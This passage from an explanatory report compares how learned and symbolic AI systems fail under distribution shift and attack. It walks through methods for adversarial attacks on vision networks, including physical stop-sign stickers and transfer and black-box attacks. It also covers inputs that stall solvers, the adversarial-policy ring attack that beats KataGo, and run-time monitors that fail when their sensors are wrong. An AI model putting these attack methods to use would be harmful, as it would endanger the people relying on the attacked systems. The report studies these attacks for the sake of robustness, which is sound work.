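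$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the system's answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve to its left. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the network says "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for the other 10%. Then

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and the cloud moves with the image. In the worst case, all the "dog" images lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the opponent moves the image straight towards it. If 90% of the cloud is on the "cat" side, the centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is $1.28 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Most of the cloud stays on the "cat" side until the centre crosses the boundary.

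The true probabilities are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from a large sample and use cautious limits. The certificate can therefore be wrong, but they can make this as unlikely as they like by taking more samples.

On ImageNet, they had to give up a lot of accuracy. The table shows their best result for each radius.

| Certified radius | Photographs with a correct, certified answer | Accuracy without an attack |
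|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These distances are small for a whole photograph. In the linear example, the opponent changed 150,000 values by 0.01 each. Nobody would notice this change, but its total length is $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}000} \approx 3.9$, about six times the certified radius of 0.64. A sticker that covers 5% of the picture and changes the colours there by half their range produces a change of length about 43.

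The certificate also doesn't cover a small rotation of the camera, which can change many pixels a lot. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual form of smoothing certifies only this one kind of distance, and that researchers have worked on others. Even within the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, so if the network mistook a cat for a dog in the original image, it will keep doing so. This is the specification problem from software verification again, since "small changes don't matter" is only part of what people want from an image classifier.

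### Stickers on real signs

An opponent who wants to fool a car's vision network usually has to change the scene itself, because they can't edit the camera's images. The change has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The usual method is to simulate many views of an object and look for a pattern that causes the network to make errors in as many of them as possible. The pattern can be visible if it looks harmless, like graffiti.

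Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their network misclassified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames taken outdoors from a moving car. However, the researchers knew the network's weights, and they tested only its ability to classify signs, not a complete driving system.

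Published attacks on traffic sign recognition have worked much less often on commercial cars than earlier research had suggested. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on cars on the market. Some worked every time on particular functions of particular cars, but most did not carry over.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so stickers meant to hide a stop sign have to work in every frame. If they worked in 84.8% of frames, and each frame were independent, they would hide the sign in all 20 of 20 frames only about 4% of the time. The true chance would be higher because neighbouring frames are similar. The same memory could help an opponent who shows the car a false sign, since the car might have to misread only one frame.

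### Attacking rules and proofs

An opponent can also study written rules and stay just outside them. US banks, for example, must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so some people split a larger sum into several deposits. This is illegal, and banks have added further rules to catch it.

Keeping the rule secret may not help for long. Suppose a fraud filter blocks payments above a secret whole-dollar limit somewhere below $10,000. The opponent tries $5,000, then $2,500 if that is blocked or $7,500 if it goes through. Each payment halves the remaining range, so 14 are enough to find the limit exactly, unless the filter detects the pattern.

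A rule that uses only a few facts avoids one weakness of image networks, which an opponent can fool with thousands of tiny changes to the input. The payment filter checks the amount, so an opponent can't get a $9,000 payment through by changing other details. They have to lower the amount, and smaller payments may be less useful to them.

An opponent can supply false premises instead of avoiding the rules. MYCIN had to rely on what its user typed, so false laboratory results would lead it to recommend the wrong drug even though its medical rules were sound. Pouring oil on the road makes the braking proof's assumption of dry asphalt false. An opponent who can insert a fact that contradicts another can get a logic-based program to prove anything.

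Solvers have a different weakness, which is that an opponent can give them problems that take too long to solve. A famous example is the question of whether 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. A person sees at once that they can't, but written in logic, the problem has 420 yes-or-no variables and 4,221 conditions. Many solvers rely on a rule called resolution, which combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C". In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof that the pigeons don't fit grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, so a solver without a special method for counting can run almost indefinitely.

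An opponent might not even need an inherently hard problem, because they could search for a change of names that makes the solver fail. Some name changes did this in the Mariposa study. A time limit turns either attack into a visible failure, unless other software hides it, as IronFleet's build program did.

### What the opponent has to know

The fast gradient sign method needs the network's weights, which a company can keep secret. But an attack on one network often works on another. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a network with two layers of 200 units, then showed them to a smaller network. The smaller network got 20.3% wrong, although stronger random noise caused no errors. When the images were altered to fool the smaller network instead, the larger one got only 6.6% wrong. They also found that attacks worked across networks trained on separate sets of images.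 An opponent can therefore design attacks on their own network, though with less success than if they had the real weights.

An opponent may not need to know the image in advance. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that each fool a network when added to most natural images, and that also work on other networks. An opponent who can send inputs to the real system and see its answers can improve an attack by trial and error.

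| Target | What the opponent needs | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Network with known weights | The weights and the input | A confident wrong answer |
| Network with secret weights | A similar network, or many tries on the real one | The same, but less reliably |
| Expert system | The rules, or enough tries to infer them | A case that no rule catches |
| System that relies on a proof | An assumption they can make false, or a gap in the specification | A failure that the proof doesn't rule out |
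| Solver | A type of problem it handles badly, and a way to submit one | A long delay or no answer |

A sound prover depends least on secrecy. Anyone can read the code of Lean's kernel, but this won't help them get a false statement accepted from true axioms unless they find a bug. Randomized smoothing gives a network a limited version of the same protection. An attack within the certified radius will fail even if the opponent knows every weight.

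## How do learned, symbolic and combined systems compare on the same task?

Researchers have tested learned and symbolic systems on the same tasks in medical diagnosis, planning and predicting how much power a ship needs. This is fairer than comparing scores from different tests. For example, MYCIN's score on meningitis cases and a neural network's score on blurred photographs can't show which kind of system is more brittle.

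### Diagnosing 36 difficult patients

DXplain is an expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It covers more than 2,680 diseases and ranks those that best explain a patient's symptoms and test results. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the versions of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 available in March 2024. The researchers work at the laboratory that built DXplain.

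The study used 36 real cases from three academic medical centres. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the cases had been published, so the language models probably hadn't seen them in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the right one was among them.

The language models received each case as ordinary text. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three doctors marked the findings in each case, and two researchers translated every finding that at least two of the doctors had marked into those terms. DXplain's score therefore depends on a lot of skilled human work.

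| System | Right diagnosis listed, without laboratory results | Right diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | In the first five, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 of 36 (56%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 14 of 36 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 13 of 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 21 of 36 (58%) | 8 of 36 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 56% to 84% for DXplain's 72% and about 48% to 78% for ChatGPT's 64%.

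DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses, so its misses were within its domain. One patient with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, had felt chest pain for three weeks, and DXplain weighted that long duration too heavily against a tear. In another case, the entry for a rare blood disorder lacked one of the patient's laboratory findings. People can correct both entries, as they could MYCIN's rules.

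The two systems often missed the diagnosis in different patients. Counting every version of the test, DXplain listed the right diagnosis at least once for 27 patients and ChatGPT for 24, but together they covered 31. Part of that gain comes from having two lists of 25 diagnoses instead of one.

Much stronger language models have since replaced the two in this study. They may well do better than DXplain, since ChatGPT-4 was only three cases behind, but a test on 36 cases could confirm only a very large lead. DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 26 cases, and a new model would have to list it in at least 34 to be significantly better by Fisher's exact test.

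How researchers run the test may matter as much as which system they choose. Feldman and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 listed the right diagnosis among its first five in 36% of cases, but they cite another study of the same 36 cases in which it did so within its first six 61% of the time. One extra place on the list can hardly explain that gap, so the wording of the request or the strictness of the marking probably contributed.

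### Blocks with new names

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A classical planner is a symbolic program that receives the starting state, the goal and a description of each action. For example, the action "unstack C from A" has these conditions and effects:

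- **Before:** C is on A, nothing is on C, and the hand is empty.
- **After:** the hand holds C, and nothing is on A.

The planner tries actions whose conditions hold, updates the state and continues until it reaches the goal. Any plan it returns is correct if the description is correct. Like a theorem prover, it can run out of time before it finds a plan.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested language models and Fast Downward, a classical planner, on 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and needing at most 16 steps. It then renamed the actions and relations, first with misleading words and then with random strings.

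| Names in the problem | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 97.8% | 100% |
| Misleading words | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 100% |

Renaming clearly lowered the scores of o1-preview, OpenAI's new reasoning model at the time, since chance can account for only about 4 points either way. Older models did far worse. The best of them solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and none reached 5% on the version with misleading words. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the renamed problems even when the researchers told it what each new word meant.

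*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar fall in another domain, Logistics, where o1-preview went from 94% to 52% after renaming.

Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 of the Blocksworld problems impossible to solve. With the ordinary names, o1-preview correctly identified 27% of them as impossible, but for 54% it produced a full plan that couldn't work. These plans are silent failures, since a user would have to check the steps to find the mistake.

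### Why renaming leaves the planner untouched

A planner compares names only to see whether they are the same. Let $\sigma$ be a renaming that gives every symbol its own new name and uses it everywhere. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, then

$$s \xrightarrow{\;a\;} s' \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sigma(s) \xrightarrow{\;\sigma(a)\;} \sigma(s').$$

If we rename "on" to "xqz" in the state, the goal and the actions, every condition that held before still holds, so we can turn a plan for the old problem into a plan for the new one by renaming its steps.

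This guarantees that the same solutions exist, but a search may not find them equally fast. A planner that broke ties alphabetically might explore different moves after a renaming. Similarly, renaming symbols made some SMT solver queries time out in the Mariposa study. On these small problems, renaming made no difference to Fast Downward, which averaged 0.265 seconds on all three versions.

A language model has learned from texts in which "stack" and "table" appear in familiar contexts. Replacing those words with other names removes the clues, so a problem with the same logic can fall outside the model's domain.

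The planner fails when the renaming is inconsistent. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 134 simulated household tasks. In some of them, the goal and the actions used different words for the same thing, such as "heated" and "hot". Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goal words also appeared in the actions, and none of the other 75. When the goal called for something "heated", for example, no action produced anything with that label, so the planner could not reach the goal.

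EvoPlan uses a language model to match the two sets of words before planning, and it solved 98.5% of the tasks. This test required a general knowledge of English, which was a handicap when names were misleading. But if the model matched two words wrongly, the resulting plan could be valid for the wrong goal.

### Newer models against the best planners

Language models have since caught up with classical planners on many problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks across eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each planner had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. Each language model had one attempt and no tools, and an independent program, VAL, checked its plan.

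| System | Type | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 planning competition, could easily be due to chance. If we treat the results as independent samples, the difference between two such totals has a standard error of about 13 tasks. GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks after renaming is about four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real.

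Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks is too small to distinguish from chance. Its written reasoning shows it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it lost 7 tasks in those domains and 7 in the four it never recognised, which suggests recognition explains little of its success.

The totals also depend on the mix of tasks. Each of the three planners in the study solved all 45 elevator problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. On a task about making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Scorpion Maidu would have ranked first if the test had included more elevator problems and fewer sandwich problems.

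Some later comparisons favour the language models much more strongly. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and Fast Downward only 13 within 300 seconds. But the researchers deliberately chose problems that are hard for classical planners, so the result can't show which system is better in general.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from their own company, Google. They asked it to collect one block from each of many towers and stack these blocks in a given order. The symbolic planner LAMA had difficulty at about 25 blocks, but Gemini found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 blocks.

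Gemini was still unreliable. It solved about 58% of the problems in this series, and only 21% with the shortest plan. The task also has an easy solution, because the solver can clear each tower in turn. If $d_i$ blocks lie on top of the $i$th of $k$ goal blocks, the shortest plan has

$$2\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k) + 2\,(k-1)$$

steps: two to move each covering block to the table, and two to place each goal block after the first. A short program written for this task could follow that recipe with any number of blocks. Gemini apparently found the recipe, while LAMA searched through combinations that a person would ignore.

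Frontier language models now match good planners on difficult tests, but when they fail, they may return a plan with an impossible step, whereas a planner that runs out of time returns no plan. Corrêa and colleagues could count these errors only because they checked every plan with the validator VAL.

### How much power does a ship need?

Shipping companies predict engine power to choose routes and load enough fuel. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) uses four years of readings from one cargo ship to compare neural networks with a symbolic model owned by DeepSea, a company involved in the study.

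The models learned from about 530,000 readings of conditions such as speed, wind and time since the last hull cleaning. Time since cleaning matters because plants and animals that grow on the hull can change the power a ship needs even when speed and weather stay the same. The researchers then tested the models on familiar conditions and on shifted ones, with different dates and wind strengths.

A second set of tests replaced measured power with the output of a physics model. The researchers could then create 2.5 million combinations of conditions, including ones that captains avoid, such as high speed in severe weather. These combinations can expose shortcuts, such as treating high speed as a sign of calm seas.

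The table gives the typical error in kilowatts, measured as root mean square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily. The variational network learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.

| Model | Real data, familiar | Real data, shifted | Physics data, familiar | Physics data, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1,296 | 1,985 | 1,084 | 1,487 |
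| Variational network | 1,255 | 1,916 | 1,072 | 1,458 |
| Symbolic model | 1,403 | 2,366 | 1,120 | 1,213 |

Malinin and colleagues conclude that the symbolic model is weaker overall but fails less badly in unfamiliar situations. The last column supports this. Moving from familiar physics data to all combinations raised the symbolic model's error by 8% and the standard network's by 37%.

On the real ship, unlike in the physics test, the shift hurt the symbolic model more than the standard network. It raised the symbolic model's error by 69% and the network's by 53%, and the symbolic model was the worst in both conditions. The physics test may favour a model built from formulas, because a formula also produced the correct answers. The real sea includes influences that neither the formula nor the sensors capture. All the readings come from one ship, and readings a minute apart are very similar,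 so the results may not hold for other ships.

The networks did better when the researchers took their uncertainty into account. One way to measure it is to train $M$ copies of a model. Copy $m$ predicts an average power $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, which describes how widely the true value might vary around that average. The total uncertainty is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2,$$

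where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average prediction of all the copies. The second part grows when the copies disagree, which often happens in unfamiliar conditions. If two copies predict 5,000 and 9,000 kW, that part alone corresponds to a standard deviation of 2,000 kW.

Malinin and colleagues scored each model by replacing its predictions with the correct answers one at a time, most uncertain first, and averaging the error measured after each replacement. Suppose four predictions have squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 3. Correcting the worst one first reduces the average to 0.75, but correcting one of the others first reduces it only to 2.75. A model therefore gets a better score if it is most uncertain about its largest errors.

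By this measure, the variational network about matched the symbolic model on all combinations of conditions, scoring 4.53 against 4.55, where lower is better. With ten copies of each model, the standard network scored 4.20 and the symbolic model 4.41. The networks still made larger errors, but their uncertainty better indicated where those errors were.

This advantage depends on having a better source of answers for the uncertain cases. The score is calculated as if a perfect answer were available for each one, but a ship's captain has no such source. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how route-planning software should use the uncertainty.

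### One part proposes and another checks

A symbolic program can check a language model's plans, much as Lean checks its proofs. Nukapotula and colleagues report that language models working alone solved none of the Blocksworld problems with misleading names. In EvoPlan, the symbolic checker VAL identifies the failed step and the missing condition so the model can try again. With this feedback, Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, solved 74% of the problems. A simpler loop that repaired one plan at a time solved 88%.

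Researchers can ask the model once for a program that guides the planner, instead of asking it for every plan. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a heuristic, a function $h$ that estimates how far each state is from the goal. The planner then uses hill climbing, always moving to a state with a lower $h$ and stopping if there is none.

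For hill climbing to succeed, every state it can reach must have a next state $s'$ with

$$h(s') < h(s),$$

until it arrives at the goal. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. A heuristic that counts unfinished goals gives the starting state a value of 1. Lifting C off A is the right first move, but A still isn't on B, so the value stays at 1 and the planner gets stuck. Counting the remaining moves instead gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 as the robot unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B.

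A checking program looks for states where the planner would get stuck and sends the first one it finds back to Gemini, along with the values of the neighbouring states. In 30 runs across ten domains, Gemini needed an average of 3.4 attempts to write a heuristic that passed. An earlier method generated 25 heuristics per domain and kept the best. Checking took about 11 minutes per domain, compared with 206 hours of processor time for the earlier method.

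The heuristics also worked on nearly all of the 900 test tasks, most of which were much larger than the training tasks. This doesn't prove that they always work, because the checker examined only the training tasks and passed any task in which it found no fault within 30 seconds. But a bad heuristic can't make the planner take an illegal step, so the planner usually just fails to finish, which is easy to see.

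### Rules learned from a network's mistakes

In *FFNSL* (2021), Cunnington, Law and colleagues used the two parts in the opposite order. A neural network read images, and a symbolic program learned rules from its output. One task was to work out what makes a Sudoku grid valid from pictures of grids labelled "valid" or "invalid". The network had learned to read upright digits, but the researchers rotated some by 90 degrees.

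The symbolic program looks for a set of rules $H$ with the lowest score

$$\text{score}(H) = \text{length}(H) + \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{unexplained}} \text{penalty}(e).$$

Each example that the rules fail to explain adds a penalty, which is smaller if the network was unsure of the digits. Suppose a correct set of rules has length 6 and fails to explain five misread grids, each with a penalty of 1. Its score is 6 + 5 = 11. A set of length 14 that includes exceptions for those grids scores 14, so the program chooses the shorter, correct set.

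Cunnington and colleagues compared this method on four tasks with deep networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The method was more accurate than systems trained on the same amount of data until about 80% of the test examples had shifted. It works less well if the network is confident about its mistakes, because the mislabelled examples then carry large penalties, so the researchers also tried a network designed to give low confidence on unfamiliar images.

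### What happens when the facts are wrong

Correct Sudoku rules can still give the wrong answer if the network misreads the grid. If it reads a sideways 2 as a 5, a valid row may appear to contain two 5s, and the rules will reject it. A misreading can also hide a real repetition. In both cases, the explanation based on the rules will look convincing to someone who can't see the original picture.

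The same problem affects a planner that relies on a camera. If vision software gets each of 20 facts right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole description is correct only 82% of the time. The effect depends on which fact is wrong:

- If the software overlooks a door, the planner may find no route and report failure.
- If it describes a locked door as open, the planner returns a plan that fails when the robot reaches the door.
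- If it misreads the goal, the robot may carry out the wrong task perfectly.

The last error is the hardest to notice, and current systems are prone to it. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), which connects models that read images to a symbolic planner, identifies reading the goal as the main bottleneck. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the goal almost perfectly, but a smaller model did much worse.

Feedback from the planner can correct some of these errors. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote the planner's input. As the number of objects rose from 10 to 40, the planner's success rate fell from about 13% to 9%. When the model could revise its work using the planner's feedback, the rate at 40 objects was about 42%. In a delivery domain, feedback raised the rate from about 13% to 78%. Many of the original files had correct grammar but left out necessary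 facts, such as which places were connected. This feedback helps when an error prevents the planner from finding a plan, but it doesn't reveal a wrong goal that the robot can reach.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance limits what a learned controller can do while it operates. A monitor watches the system and hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the learned one can cause an accident. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

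The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks at a steady speed. The monitor must therefore switch once an obstacle is less than 42 metres away. Until then, the learned controller can drive however it likes at that speed, and engineers don't need to prove anything about its millions of weights.

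The US Air Force has used a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16s since 2014 to protect human pilots, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. Just before a crash would become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Its response doesn't depend on why the pilot failed to react, so the same idea could protect AI-flown fighters.

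But the backup depends on correct measurements. If the car's sensor overestimates every distance by 10 metres, the monitor will switch to the backup when the obstacle is at most 32 metres away. Even if the brakes work exactly as described in the proof, the car will still hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (over 30 km/h) or more. If the sensor misses the obstacle completely, the monitor never switches. An F-16 has the same problem if its position data is wrong or its terrain map is outdated.

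Nukapotula and colleagues tested a less strict version, in which a program learned safety limits on speed, distance and similar quantities from recordings of acceptable driving. If a learned driving system's next action would break a limit when another vehicle or a pedestrian was close, the program replaced it with the safest available action. In a driving simulation, collisions fell from 14 to 4. If the program had made no difference and collisions were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

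In a larger test of 1,839 pairs of runs with simulated pedestrians, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one navigation system and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another, with almost no change in how often they reached their destination. However, learned limits don't offer the guarantee of a verified controller. A similar set of limits flagged only 52% of 1,696 recorded contacts with people and raised false alarms in 22% of the recordings without contact.

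The backup also needs a safe action to take. In one of five simulated factory missions, a robot hit someone because it couldn't find a permitted route through a dense crowd in time. Simple responses are useful because they are fast. In tests on a real robot, a basic reaction to a person who came too close took about a fifth of a second, while a new plan from the language model took about 18 seconds.

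### How the types compare

The table brings together the evidence on each type of system, both alone and in combination.

| Type of system | What a shift does | Is failure visible? | What an opponent can exploit | What repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Leaves cases without a suitable rule, or makes old rules wrong | Only if no rule applies or the answer looks absurd | Gaps between rules, and false answers to the program's questions | Little for one faulty rule, but constant expert work if the domain keeps changing |
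| Theorem prover or planner | Nothing if its description stays true, though larger problems may take too long | Yes for a timeout, no for a false assumption or wrong goal | False assumptions, gaps in the specification, and problems that take too long to search | A corrected description and a new search or proof |
| Deep network or language model | Raises the error rate, sometimes suddenly | Often not, though uncertainty estimates can help | Small changes to the input, found with the weights or by trial and error | New data, retraining and a full set of new tests |
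| Learned proposer with a symbolic checker | Reduces the number of answers that pass | Yes, if the checker has the right specification | Gaps in the specification, and problems that use up the search time | More attempts or training, with the same checker |
| Network that supplies facts to symbolic rules | Makes correct rules act on wrong facts | Often not, unless the facts conflict or a plan fails in use | The network's inputs | Retraining or better sensors, usually with the same rules |
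| Learned controller with a verified backup | Makes the backup take over more often | Yes when the backup takes over, no if the monitor has false measurements | The monitor's sensors, and situations that trigger the backup repeatedly | Little proof work if only the learned part changes, but new proofs if the vehicle or its limits change |

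## Why did AI succeed in games, code and music, and how solid is that success?

Brittle systems can still be very successful. AI programs play Go better than any person, can translate a large piece of software into another programming language in days, and make songs that listeners often can't tell from human ones. Five properties of a task make this kind of success easier:

- Developers have an exact simulator of the task, as in a board game, or plentiful data to learn from.
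- A program can check whether a result is right, so nobody has to mark millions of attempts by hand.
- Errors are cheap. A program can lose a game of Go and start again, which an army can't do with a battle.
- The rules stay the same between training and use, which limits distribution shift.
- Many different answers are acceptable, so the system doesn't have to find a single right one.

Games, code and music have these properties to different degrees.

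| Property | Go | Code | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator or data | Exact simulator | Plentiful data, and a computer can run any program | Plentiful data, but mainly for popular styles |
| Automatic checking | Complete | As good as the tests | Almost none |
| Cheap errors | Yes | Yes before release, often not afterwards | Yes |
| Stable rules | Yes | Mostly, though libraries and users' needs change | Mostly, though tastes change |
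| Many acceptable answers | Often, but one bad move can lose the game | Yes, since many programs can do the same job | Yes, almost without limit |

### How self-play works

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go programs had been stuck at the level of strong amateurs for years, and people thought machines would not beat the best players for at least another decade.

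In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Every player knows these rules in advance, unlike the rules of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

The strongest Go programs learn by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. KataGo, a powerful program that anyone can download, has a neural network that mainly outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the network to focus on promising moves. Go programmers call each step of this search a visit.

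Training then adjusts the network to predict what the search preferred and who won the game. In AlphaZero, the later DeepMind program whose method KataGo follows, the penalty for one position is essentially

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a).$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and $v$ is the network's forecast of $z$. For each move $a$, $p(a)$ is the network's probability and $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. If the search made 60 of its 100 visits to one move, 30 to another and 10 to a third, the sum pushes the network towards probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better than the network's first guess, so copying it improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

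The rules of a game determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can produce as many correctly labelled games as its owners can pay for, without anyone having to supply examples.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but had no access to the network's weights.

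The first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The attack worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a deeper weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then quietly surrounds the ring and captures it. The table shows how often this worked against the original KataGo.

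| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best people when it searches with 4,096 visits. Increasing the search to 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games.

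The adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single rating per player can't describe these results, because the adversary would have to rank both above KataGo and below the amateurs. KataGo's high rating is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent unlike the ones it has met.

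People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

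For most of a game that KataGo goes on to lose, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often doesn't drop sharply until one move before the capture. A rule that called in a human player whenever KataGo's confidence dropped would therefore do so too late.

### Why superhuman play left the weakness in place

Self-play rewards good results in the games that self-play produces. If a ring decided one in a million of those games, learning to defend rings would raise KataGo's win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so training would give almost no reward for learning it. But an opponent who knows the weakness can create a ring in nearly every game.

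KataGo trained against copies of itself, which had the same blind spot. If neither copy recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and the loss that would have corrected the error never happens. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably end in a strategy that nobody can exploit. Those versions can play an unlimited number of games, whereas real training has to stop, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

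Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries to attack each one.

| Defence | New ring attacks against it | KataGo-style search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Won 65% | 4,096 visits |
| Practise on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Won 56% | 65,536 visits |
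| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Won 42% | 65,536 visits |
| A different type of neural network | Won 78% | 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games in the middle of a ring attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but new adversaries used larger rings that the program still misjudged. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits with a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

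Each of the nine rounds of attack and defence trained an adversary to find a weakness in KataGo, then trained KataGo against that adversary. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary, but a new one that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions still won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The defence made attacks harder without removing the underlying fault. People see all these rings of stones as much alike and find them equally easy to defend.

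KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals but was still vulnerable to attacks that use ring-shaped groups. They now consider self-play a likely cause, but they haven't tested strong programs that learned in another way. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may resist the attacks better.

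Go has an exact simulator, perfect scoring and fixed rules, and few of the fields in which people use AI offer such good conditions for training. The program became far better than any person in ordinary games, and Go players still learn from it. But despite these conditions, it was still vulnerable to an opponent looking for its weakest point.

### Tests as a checker for code

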